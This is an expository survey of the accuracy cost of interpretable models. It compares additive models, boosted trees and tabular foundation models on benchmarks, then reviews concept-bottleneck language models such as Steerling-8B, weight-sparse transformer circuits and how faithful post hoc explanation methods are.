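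A strict trade-off would mean that a more readable model always predicts less well, so a few counterexamples are enough to disprove it. Kruschel and colleagues provide them, and tuned their models more fairly than most earlier comparisons did. Their conclusion still allows for a small average loss of accuracy, or a large loss on some data sets. They also judged readability themselves and didn't test whether other people understood the plots.

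The average loss again appears small in more recent results. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six models on 40 data sets. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094, the EBM 0.9080 and XGBoost 0.9079. On the 16 artificial ones, the EBM was half a point ahead of the boosted trees. Two versions of a new model designed to stay compact trailed these three by 0.6 to 1.4 points on average. Keeping the model additive therefore barely lowered AUC, but also keeping it compact lowered it by about one point.

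Studies of particular fields mostly show the same pattern. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, found that interpretable models, even those using only 2.2% of the information about each patient, had AUCs 0.2 to 0.9 points below the best opaque ones. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review, found that neither method consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more columns, though their advantage narrowed over time. By contrast, Fabian Obster found that more interpretable models tended to predict less well on bicycle traffic data from four cities. This may be because the traffic depends on combinations such as the hour and the type of day, which the simplest models can't represent.

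### Transparent models against one another

The largest recent study of transparent models is *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Mattia Billa and colleagues. They tested nine methods for predicting quantities (regression) on 137 data sets, and seven for predicting yes-or-no outcomes (classification) on 79. Four methods appear in both groups, so the study covers twelve in all, from linear models and decision trees to EBMs. It involved over 700,000 training runs.

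In regression, the methods ranked fairly consistently. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best. Properties of the data, such as how close to linear the relationships were, also partly predicted which method would do best. In classification, the rankings were not stable, and the same properties did not help in choosing a method. This may be partly because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a quantity, so noise more easily hides the differences between models.

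Methods that search for the smallest adequate model take longer to train, a pattern that Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". GOSDT's slow training of optimal trees is one example. A bank that trains a scoring model once a year can easily accept the longer training time, but a company that retrains its models every hour may not be able to.

The study excludes opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy a builder loses by choosing a transparent one. An EBM that ranks first among nine transparent methods could be as accurate as the best opaque model or far less accurate. The missing comparison matters most in regression, where EBMs look strongest.

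### Pretrained models move ahead

Tabular foundation models have recently overtaken boosted trees as the strongest opaque models on tabular data. These are neural networks that learn from a huge number of tables before anyone uses them on a new one. Many train only on artificial tables, which a program generates from random networks of cause and effect. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model with about 29 million parameters. The first stage of its training alone used roughly 32 million artificial tables.

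A bank using such a model gives it past loans and new applicants together. The network predicts the new outcomes in a single pass, without changing its weights. This makes it opaque in an unusual way, because the bank never gets a model of its own that it could print out. The rule for judging an applicant exists only in the network's response to all the past loans at once.

The best public record of how these models compare is TabArena, a benchmark whose standings change as developers submit new models. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) describe its procedure in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*. TabArena meets the conditions for a fair comparison well. It uses 51 hand-picked data sets, standard versions of each program, extensive tuning and repeated nested cross-validation. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the October 2026 standings, which covered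 99 entries. The table below shows a selection. "Tuned" entries also combine several trained versions of the model.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average rank out of 99 | Error gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 6.2 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 6.5 | 3.3% |
| TabFM | foundation model | 1,781 | 12.3 | 6.6% |
| TabPFN-3 | foundation model | 1,626 | 20.8 | 11.7% |
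| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 1,561 | 25.4 | 12.5% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,411 | 38.7 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,359 | 43.9 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1,254 | 55.0 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned | linear model | 988 | 80.1 | 33.8% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, reflects how often a model beats the others. The last column compares each model with the best entry on each data set and shows how much lower that entry's error was, on average. The best EBM entry came 58th.

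The EBM's rating implies that tuned XGBoost would beat it on about 65% of data sets and TabFM on about 95%. But a model can win nearly every time by a small margin, so the size of the lead also matters. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.90 on a yes-or-no task, TabArena's average gaps for classification suggest that tuned XGBoost would reach about 0.902 and TabFM about 0.916. The gaps are wider in regression. If the EBM's typical error were 100 bicycles, XGBoost's would be about 94 and TabFM's about 87. These conversions are rough because they apply an average to a single case, and TabArena has only 13 regression data sets.

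The earlier finding of no accuracy gap holds up fairly well against boosted trees in classification, less well in regression, and not at all against the best foundation models. A lead of one or two points of AUC would be worth a lot to a company screening millions of payments, but a hospital might reasonably give it up for a model that its doctors can check. The rankings don't include single decision trees or rule lists, so they don't show how far behind a model short enough to fit on an index card would be.

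*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger lead, with an average AUC of 0.908 for TabICLv2 and 0.876 for CatBoost across 153 classification data sets. The abstract calls the CatBoost baseline tuned, but the experiment used the same CatBoost settings for every data set, which probably exaggerates the 3.2-point lead. Tuning can change which model ranks higher. In TabArena, the tuned EBM is 45 rating points above XGBoost with its default settings but 105 below tuned XGBoost, so a researcher who tuned only the EBM would wrongly conclude that it was the better model.

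### Transparent models with opaque guides

A foundation model may help improve a transparent one, for example by selecting which pairs of features to include in an EBM. The usual method adds pairs one at a time and can miss useful combinations. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the foundation model TabPFN-2 to select them instead. The paper's method, TabDistill, gives TabPFN-2 the data, then hides different sets of columns and records which combinations change the predictions by more than the sum of their separate effects. The combinations that come up most often become terms in an EBM, which learns its curves and surfaces from the real data.

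The finished EBM doesn't need TabPFN-2 to make predictions, and people can read it like any other EBM. On 79 small data sets, EBMs with these terms ranked higher on average than EBMs with terms chosen in the usual way. In a comparison of six models on regression data, the guided EBM had an average rank of about 2.3, behind TabPFN at 1.6 but ahead of XGBoost at 3.3.

This is promising, but Jia and colleagues report ranks, which don't show how much error the guidance removed. The comparison with XGBoost also leaves out an unguided EBM, which might have beaten XGBoost too. Every data set had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten columns. Choosing the right pairs is much harder with 100 columns, which have 4,950 possible pairs.

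The 2026 study of the bicycle records introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which replace surfaces with extra curves. An opaque model, by default a set of boosted trees, finds the conditions under which an input's effect changes. The CALM then fits a separate curve for each condition, such as one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. On the bicycle data, this recovered 83% of the accuracy that a plain GAM loses by leaving out pairs. Across 24 data sets, CALMs never did worse than the plain GAM, and they matched or beat an EBM with pairs on more than half. CALMs depend on the quality of the opaque model because they can't find combinations that it missed.

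Neither method copies the foundation model's predictions. Tanna and colleagues trained XGBoost to imitate TabICLv2 because they wanted fast models that run on ordinary computers. The copy's average AUC was 0.882, only 0.6 points above CatBoost's, so it kept about a fifth of TabICLv2's lead over CatBoost. Hundreds of boosted trees are still opaque, and a smaller transparent model would probably keep less of that lead. Learning from a foundation model where to look for structure may be more useful than imitating everything it does.

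### What the averages hide

An average over many data sets depends on which ones the researchers chose. Billa and colleagues dropped tables with too many missing values or more than two categories to predict. TabArena's 51 data sets are all used on the assumption that new rows resemble the old ones. A lender can't assume this, because next year's applicants may face different interest rates.

A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 data sets, including some whose test rows come from a later time or different groups than the training rows. In figures reproduced by Cheng and colleagues, TabICLv2's lead over tuned LightGBM shrinks from 150 rating points on TabArena to 20 on BeyondArena, and TabFM's lead shrinks from 370 to 124. BeyondArena has no EBM entry, so its results can't be used to judge how well additive models handle such changes.

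Dataset size also matters. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* notes that the benchmark it examined stopped at 150,000 rows, and guesses that foundation models would rarely win on larger datasets. They can also do worse on very wide tables. Tanna and colleagues found that TabICLv2 had an AUC of 0.972 on a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, compared with 0.978 for CatBoost.

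Herre and colleagues tested whether hundreds of properties of the TabArena data sets could help predict which kind of model would do best. After they corrected for the number of properties tested, only one was reliably linked to the lead of foundation models over other models. Using it to predict the winner on a new data set worked no better than always choosing the family that usually wins. With only 51 data sets, they may have missed real patterns. For now, anyone who wants to know how much accuracy a transparent model loses on a particular data set has to train both transparent and opaque models on it.

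Benchmarks also leave out the work of improving the columns. On the bicycle records, for example, a column for "commuting hour on a working day" would help a plain GAM a lot. Benchmarks with fixed columns therefore probably understate how well transparent models perform in practice.

In other datasets, people have already condensed the evidence into informative features, which can make transparent models look better than they are. The first column in the FICO contest data is an "external risk estimate", a score that summarises other evidence about the applicant. A simple model that relies on this score inherits both the accuracy and the opacity of whatever produced it. The applicant can see how the score affected the decision but not where the score came from.

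### Curves that are hard to read

An EBM can match boosted trees in accuracy and still be difficult to understand. In the bicycle example, an EBM-style model with pairs had one curve and seven surfaces that involved the hour, so a reader has to combine eight plots to find out how the hour affects rentals. Each surface also shows the joint effect of two inputs, so the prediction no longer splits into one contribution per input. In a small study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from a CALM's curves than from surfaces.

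Surfaces can even reverse the message of the curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give this example:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

Raising both inputs by 1 raises the prediction by 0.8, because the smaller of the two also rises by 1. But a reader who looks only at the last two terms would think that raising either input lowers the prediction, because both terms are curves that slope downwards.

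Even a model with no surfaces can be misleading if its inputs are correlated. Suppose that a bank records late payments in one column and missed due dates in another, and the two are nearly always equal. The program can add any amount to one curve and subtract the same amount from the other, and almost every applicant's score will stay the same. One version of the model would attribute a refusal to late payments, and another would attribute it to missed due dates. Psychologists have the same problem with rotated factors, except that here every input has a clear and accurate name.

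Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data. An additive model using the three inputs that directly affected the outcome had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced one of these with an input that affected the outcome only indirectly, the error rose to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The errors alone would give little reason to prefer the model with the right inputs. Both models would belong to the Rashomon set, but they imply that different inputs matter. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* likewise found that different programs for fitting GAMs revealed different patterns in the same data.

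Some programs try to prevent this by penalising curves that duplicate one another. If two columns are identical, however, the program has to drop one arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing several equally accurate sets of curves to experts in the field, who may be able to tell which set makes sense. A bank that only wants to predict repayment can use any of these sets. If it also gives applicants reasons for a refusal, the reason an applicant hears may depend on which set the program found.

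## Neural networks trained to be transparent

Images and text don't come in named columns, so a network has to learn to compute useful quantities from them. Some researchers restrict the network during training to make its parts easier to understand. They can measure how much accuracy is lost by comparing the network with a similar one trained without the restriction.

### Why networks mix features together

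Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features must share neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a word is inside quotation marks.

Suppose a network has only two neurons for tracking three topics. It could represent each topic as a pair of values, one per neuron:

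- sport: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a plot, these are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To measure how much a text is about sport, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers for sport, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the text is only about sport, the total is 1 for sport and −0.5 for each of the other topics, which becomes zero. Two neurons can thus represent three topics without error when each text is about only one of them. If the text is about both sport and cooking, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and both topics get a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing neurons therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

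The first neuron in this example responds to all three topics, so it has no simple name. To give each topic its own neuron, the builder would have to add a third neuron or have the network stop representing one topic.

Giving each feature its own neuron limits a large network more than a small one, because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) describe a way to construct such directions in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between any two of their directions is at most 0.045 in absolute value, compared with 0.5 for the three topics. They also cite a theoretical result that a layer of width d can compute with up to roughly d² features. By that estimate, a layer of 1,000 neurons could compute with about a million features, and would need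 to be about 1,000 times wider to give each one its own neuron.

### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck, which gives one layer of a network its meanings in advance. To identify a bird, for example, the network first scores the photograph on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. It then predicts the species from those scores alone. Training can minimise two losses together:

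total loss = species loss + λ × concept loss

The species loss measures errors in the final answer. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from labels that people supplied, and λ sets how much those labels matter.

Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. On the X-rays, the bottleneck was no less accurate than an ordinary network. On the birds, it was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 17–18% for an ordinary network. Users could also correct the network, because changing a mistaken score for wing colour could change the predicted species.

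But a concept's score can carry information about more than that concept, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings. The network could give one species a score of 0.95 for "red wings" and the other 0.90. Both scores agree with the label, so the concept loss stays low, but the next step can use the difference to tell the species apart. A user who sees only "red wings: yes" would not know that this difference had determined the answer.

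One way to discourage leakage is to train the second step on the correct concept labels instead of the network's scores, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. When Koh and colleagues did this, the error rate on birds rose to about 24%. Some of that increase comes from the second step not having been trained on imperfect scores, but some of the jointly trained network's accuracy may have come from leakage. If so, a bottleneck whose concepts mean only what their names imply would lose more accuracy than the two or three percentage points lost by the jointly trained network.

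Prototype networks don't need concept labels. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Rudin's group introduced in 2019. It compares patches of a bird photograph with patches from training photographs, then adds up weighted similarity scores for each species. Its explanation might be that the bird's head resembles the head of a particular sparrow. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of similar networks without prototypes.

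ProtoPNet's weakness is how it measures resemblance. It compares internal representations that many layers have already processed, so patches it counts as similar may look different to a person, and patches that look similar to a person may not count as similar. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021, when they found that JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, could distort the similarity scores. A user who sees two matching patches still has to guess whether the network matched their colour, their texture or traces of file compression.

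### Steerling-8B

A modern language model trains on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for people to label the concepts by hand. Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable models, used software to label them for Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that it released in February 2026. In June, the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* described the method and its cost in full.

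The software generated hundreds of millions of tags for documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Risk and Danger". A smaller model then labelled each passage of the training text. Steerling learned to predict both these labels and missing words.

Like other language models, Steerling processes text through many layers and ends up with a long list of numbers, h, for each position. Normally, a final step converts h into a score for every possible token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

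h = k + u + r

The known part, k, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The unknown part, u, is a similar sum for 101,196 further, unnamed concepts that the model develops itself. The residual, r, is whatever remains. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, the score for each token splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the residual.

Suppose the token "shares" gets a score of 6.0, of which 1.5 comes from named concepts, 3.6 from unnamed ones and 0.9 from the residual. Guide Labs would report a "concept contribution" of 5.1/6.0, or 85%, although named concepts account for only 25%. For the finished model, the average concept contribution on new text is 87.6%. This average also counts unnamed concepts, which are internal representations that nobody has yet identified, so the average share from named concepts is at most 87.6% and could be far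 lower.

A concept may not match its name. To check this, Guide Labs found the tokens that each concept's direction makes more likely and had a language model rate how well they fitted the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs also tried to limit leakage by replacing the model's own concept scores with the correct labels for part of the training. In a trial with a smaller model, phasing out these replacements early did not change how well the model predicted text, but the rating levelled off at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. Guide Labs phased out the replacements in the last stage of Steerling's training, when doing so no longer lowered the rating.

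### How much Steerling's concepts cost

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept module, using both the usual design, which predicts the next token, and Steerling's design, which fills in hidden tokens within blocks of text. It concluded that the module causes "a small, fixed scaling offset", so the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale.

The offset is a change in the exponents of curves fitted to the results, so it doesn't translate into a fixed gap in loss. For the next-token models, the curves imply that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 13% without the concept module and by 15% with it. If the curves held at every scale, models with the module would eventually reach a lower loss than those without it. Guide Labs attributes the steeper slope to the smallest models, in which the module takes up to 89% of the parameters and makes the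 loss unusually high.

The two kinds of model can also be compared over only about a tenfold range of compute, and Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Guide Labs had no version of Steerling without concepts to compare it with, so it could check only whether Steerling continued the trend among the small concept models. It mostly did. The trend predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means that Steerling gave correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted.

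To see how the finished model performs, Guide Labs compared it with models of similar size from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
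| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 10% below their average and 23% below the best. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall largely because of mathematics. A final round of training with more mathematics and code raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4, but it still trails both models on HellaSwag. Because the models differ in training data, design and compute, we can't tell from the table how much of any gap comes from the concepts. Steerling's scores do show that a model of this size can include a concept module and still be useful.

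The small loss in performance makes sense because the residual r is defined as whatever k and u leave out, so the three parts always add up to h. The final step can therefore receive the same numbers as it would in an ordinary model. During training, Guide Labs randomly removes the residual some of the time to discourage reliance on it, but nothing forces all the information through the concepts.

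A trial with a smaller model suggests how much a strict bottleneck would reduce accuracy. The model's HellaSwag score levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. Guessing gets 25%, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. By contrast, Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several tests. The residual may matter most while the concepts are still forming, but the two results also come from models of very different sizes.

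Steerling has received little outside comment. In a short post on the forum LessWrong titled *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous writer argued that training a model's concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts did not cause its decisions. The writer also asked specialists to correct any misunderstanding.

The design partly addresses this objection, because the concept scores are part of the sum that produces the output, so changing one changes the result. But 32 ordinary layers compute those scores. They could compute an answer first and then activate whichever concepts help to produce it, and the scores would look the same either way.

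Steering partly tests whether a concept's name is accurate, because strengthening an accurately named concept should make the model's text more about it. When Guide Labs first tried this, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly it added them. It then trained the model to respond, partly by rewarding words associated with the concept. Across 72 concepts, the steered text scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency. An earlier version of the model had scored 1.16 when Guide Labs instead described the concept in the prompt. The concepts therefore have some of the effects their names imply, but Guide Labs trained the model to produce those effects, so the test is weak evidence of what the concepts do without steering.

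### Cutting most of the connections

A concept bottleneck makes one step of the computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole computation readable by allowing very few connections. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. They started with a dense network, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

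If a neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept across many neurons. To test whether this made the models simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to predict whether a variable name should be followed by ".add" or "+=", which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models that predicted code equally well.

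One circuit closes strings. Python accepts both 'hello' and "hello", but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head passes information between positions in the text. It weights each earlier position by a "key" and averages the positions' "values" using those weights. The first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
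3. The head therefore concentrates on the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
4. A positive result makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative result makes a single one more likely.

Suppose the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other positions. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the key, so the opening mark gets 148 out of 158, or 94% of the weight. If the opening mark is a single quotation mark with a value of −1, and the other values are 0, the weighted average is −0.94 and the model closes the string with a single quotation mark.

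Gao and colleagues confirmed that their circuits were sufficient by removing the rest of the model, and necessary by removing only the circuit, which badly damaged the model's performance. Even so, the four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them.

Gao and colleagues put their understanding of another circuit to a harder test by using it to predict an error in the full model. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. In a list of eight tokens, the average is 0.25 if the list is nested, with two open brackets, and 0.125 if it is flat, with one. A threshold of 0.2 would separate them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens the average falls to 0.05, so the model should misclassify it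 as flat. The full model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they use a similar method.

This is strong evidence that the researchers understood something real about the model. But they studied only three tasks in this detail, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's components had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

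### The price of sparse connections

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This matches the estimate in the comment under *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but considers it justified by the certainty that each part interacts with only a few others.

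These networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. AI chips are designed to multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and they normally spend as long on a zero as on any other number. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, almost all of that work is wasted. Training also leaves many neurons that never activate. Better methods could reduce both problems, but Gao and colleagues doubt that networks of this kind will ever be as efficient as dense ones. If the superposition hypothesis is right, there is also a deeper reason, because a network that can't pack its features together must be larger to represent the same number of them.

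In models of the same total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train an interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also hope to use smaller sparse models to explain particular behaviours of dense ones.

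### Can the small circuits be trusted?

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on a third. Drori then found several ways the search for a circuit could mislead.

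One test used a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "when" for a girl's name and "is" for a boy's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes. The search had in effect built a new program from parts of the model by choosing which others to remove.

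Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two people had opposite genders in all the examples used for the search, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found only the rule based on the second name. Such a circuit would be small, accurate on its examples and easy to explain, but it would give a false account of how the full model chooses the pronoun.

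Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is worthwhile. His searches also set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues used average values, which he thinks may have given more faithful circuits. The successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for the bracket circuit in particular. The 16-fold reduction is less secure, because it comes from comparing the sizes of circuits without showing that each one is faithful. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a search method that also tests for faithfulness.

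### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later studied single weights instead of circuits and asked whether people could describe when a given weight matters. An earlier abstract, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, had the bolder title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

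The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always applied would pass.

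| Model | Weights with a rule that worked on new text | Weights that passed a stricter test on ten more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17% | 10% |
| Drori's dense model | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text, and sparse training raised the share of weights that passed the stricter test from 1.5% to 10%. In one neuron that responds to numbers, different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which the label "detects digits" would not have shown.

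Most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. Some may have needed a rule that the method couldn't express, because its rules were simple tests on nearby words. The choice of language model also changed the results by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note, knowing that a weight matters at the word "import" doesn't explain what it does there, so even a weight with a perfect rule is only partly understood.

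### Restricting one step or all of them

Mack and colleagues tried a restriction between these two extremes. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between positions, and blocks of neurons that process each position separately. Before each of these blocks, their ParityTransformer rewrites the incoming numbers as a combination of a few directions from a large fixed set, and the block receives only that combination. A sparse autoencoder does a similar rewriting on a model that is already trained, but the ParityTransformer has to compute with the result. The attention steps are unrestricted.

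An ordinary network with 1.3 billion parameters reached about the same loss after 3 billion tokens as the ParityTransformer did after 20 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that the ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train, including the extra compute it uses on each token.

| | Steerling-8B | ParityTransformer | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training restricts | the step from the last layer to the output | the input to each block of neurons | connections throughout the network |
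| Reported cost | scores about 10% below models with 2–16 times the compute | 8–14 times the training compute | 100–1,000 times the compute |
| Where the names come from | labels supplied in advance, for a quarter of the concepts | people must find them afterwards | people must find them afterwards |

For the ParityTransformer and the weight-sparse models, researchers asked how much extra compute the models would need to match an ordinary network. Guide Labs instead compared its test scores with those of other companies' models, so its figure can't be converted into a multiple of compute.

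Even so, the huge difference between the first and last columns is easy to explain. Steerling's module contains about 4% of the model's parameters and comes after the layers that do most of the computation. Those layers can use as much superposition as any other network's, and the residual lets information bypass the concepts. Gao and colleagues restrict every layer, so their models can't use dense connections anywhere.

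The explanations differ just as much. If Steerling predicts the word "loss" in a text about a company, a user can see that the concept "Risk and Danger" contributed to the word's score, but not how the 32 layers before it derived that concept from the text. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, saying that its guarantee doesn't cover every neuron. In the string-closing circuit, a researcher can trace the prediction back to the opening quotation mark, but only after working out by hand what each neuron represents.

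## Inspecting networks that were not built to be transparent

Most neural networks in use have neither named concepts nor sparse connections, so researchers who want to understand one have to study it after training. They can summarise how its outputs depend on its inputs, or try to work out what its internal quantities represent. If it is a language model, they can also read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

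### What a partial explanation can do

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations because one that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model, and any other must be wrong in some cases. Users usually can't tell which cases those are. Rudin adds that if something goes wrong, people have to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

This is convincing for an explanation that claims to imitate the whole model. But people often ask narrower questions, which can have exactly correct answers that don't replace the model. Suppose someone with two late payments, a debt ratio of 0.5 and four-year-old accounts applies for a loan from the bank that uses the two-unit network. The score is −0.41, so the bank refuses. With one late payment, the score would be 0.11 and the bank would grant the loan. The bank can therefore truthfully tell the applicant that one fewer late payment would have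 changed the decision. It can find this out by running the network twice, and the method would work just as well on a network with billions of weights.

The bank's answer applies to only one applicant, though, and doesn't explain how the network combines late payments with debt. Problems arise when people mistake a narrow answer for a general one. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. For one photograph, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, because a saliency map shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

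### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

If a summary really describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test. They trained four kinds of opaque model on 13 real data sets and applied four explanation methods to each model:

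- Partial dependence plots (PDP) show the average prediction when one input has the same value in every row.
- Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes in one input.
- SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs.
- LIME fits a simple linear model around each case.

Selbæk and Hammer converted each explanation into one curve per input. For each new case, they read the height of every curve and added the heights, as a person would with a GAM. They fitted nothing except the overall level, so a good score had to come from the explanation itself. They then compared the results with the true outcomes and with the opaque model's predictions.

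| Predictor | AUC on the true outcomes | Share of the variation in the opaque model's predictions that it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | |
| GAM fitted to the data | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 | 70% |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 71% |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

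Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view, though they don't claim to settle the debate. The opaque models were 1.7 points more accurate than the GAM, and the best explanations conveyed almost as much about the outcome as the GAM did. A bank could therefore keep an opaque model's accuracy and still show people nearly everything a GAM would have shown them.

However, the AUCs overstate how faithful the explanations are, because two predictors can rank applicants about equally well and still disagree about many of them. Even the SHAP curves missed a fifth of the variation in the opaque models' predictions, while a GAM's curves reproduce its predictions exactly. A bank that needs to give every applicant a correct breakdown would have good reason to accept the loss of 1.7 points. It might lose less with an EBM, which can include terms for pairs of inputs, because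 the GAM in this comparison had none.

The curves mainly miss the effects of combinations. Suppose an opaque model predicts the staircase light perfectly. Since neither switch predicts the light by itself, both partial dependence curves are flat at 0.5, and someone who saw only the curves would conclude that neither switch matters. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model, but in this example even that summary is useless because it gives 0.5 for every setting of the switches.

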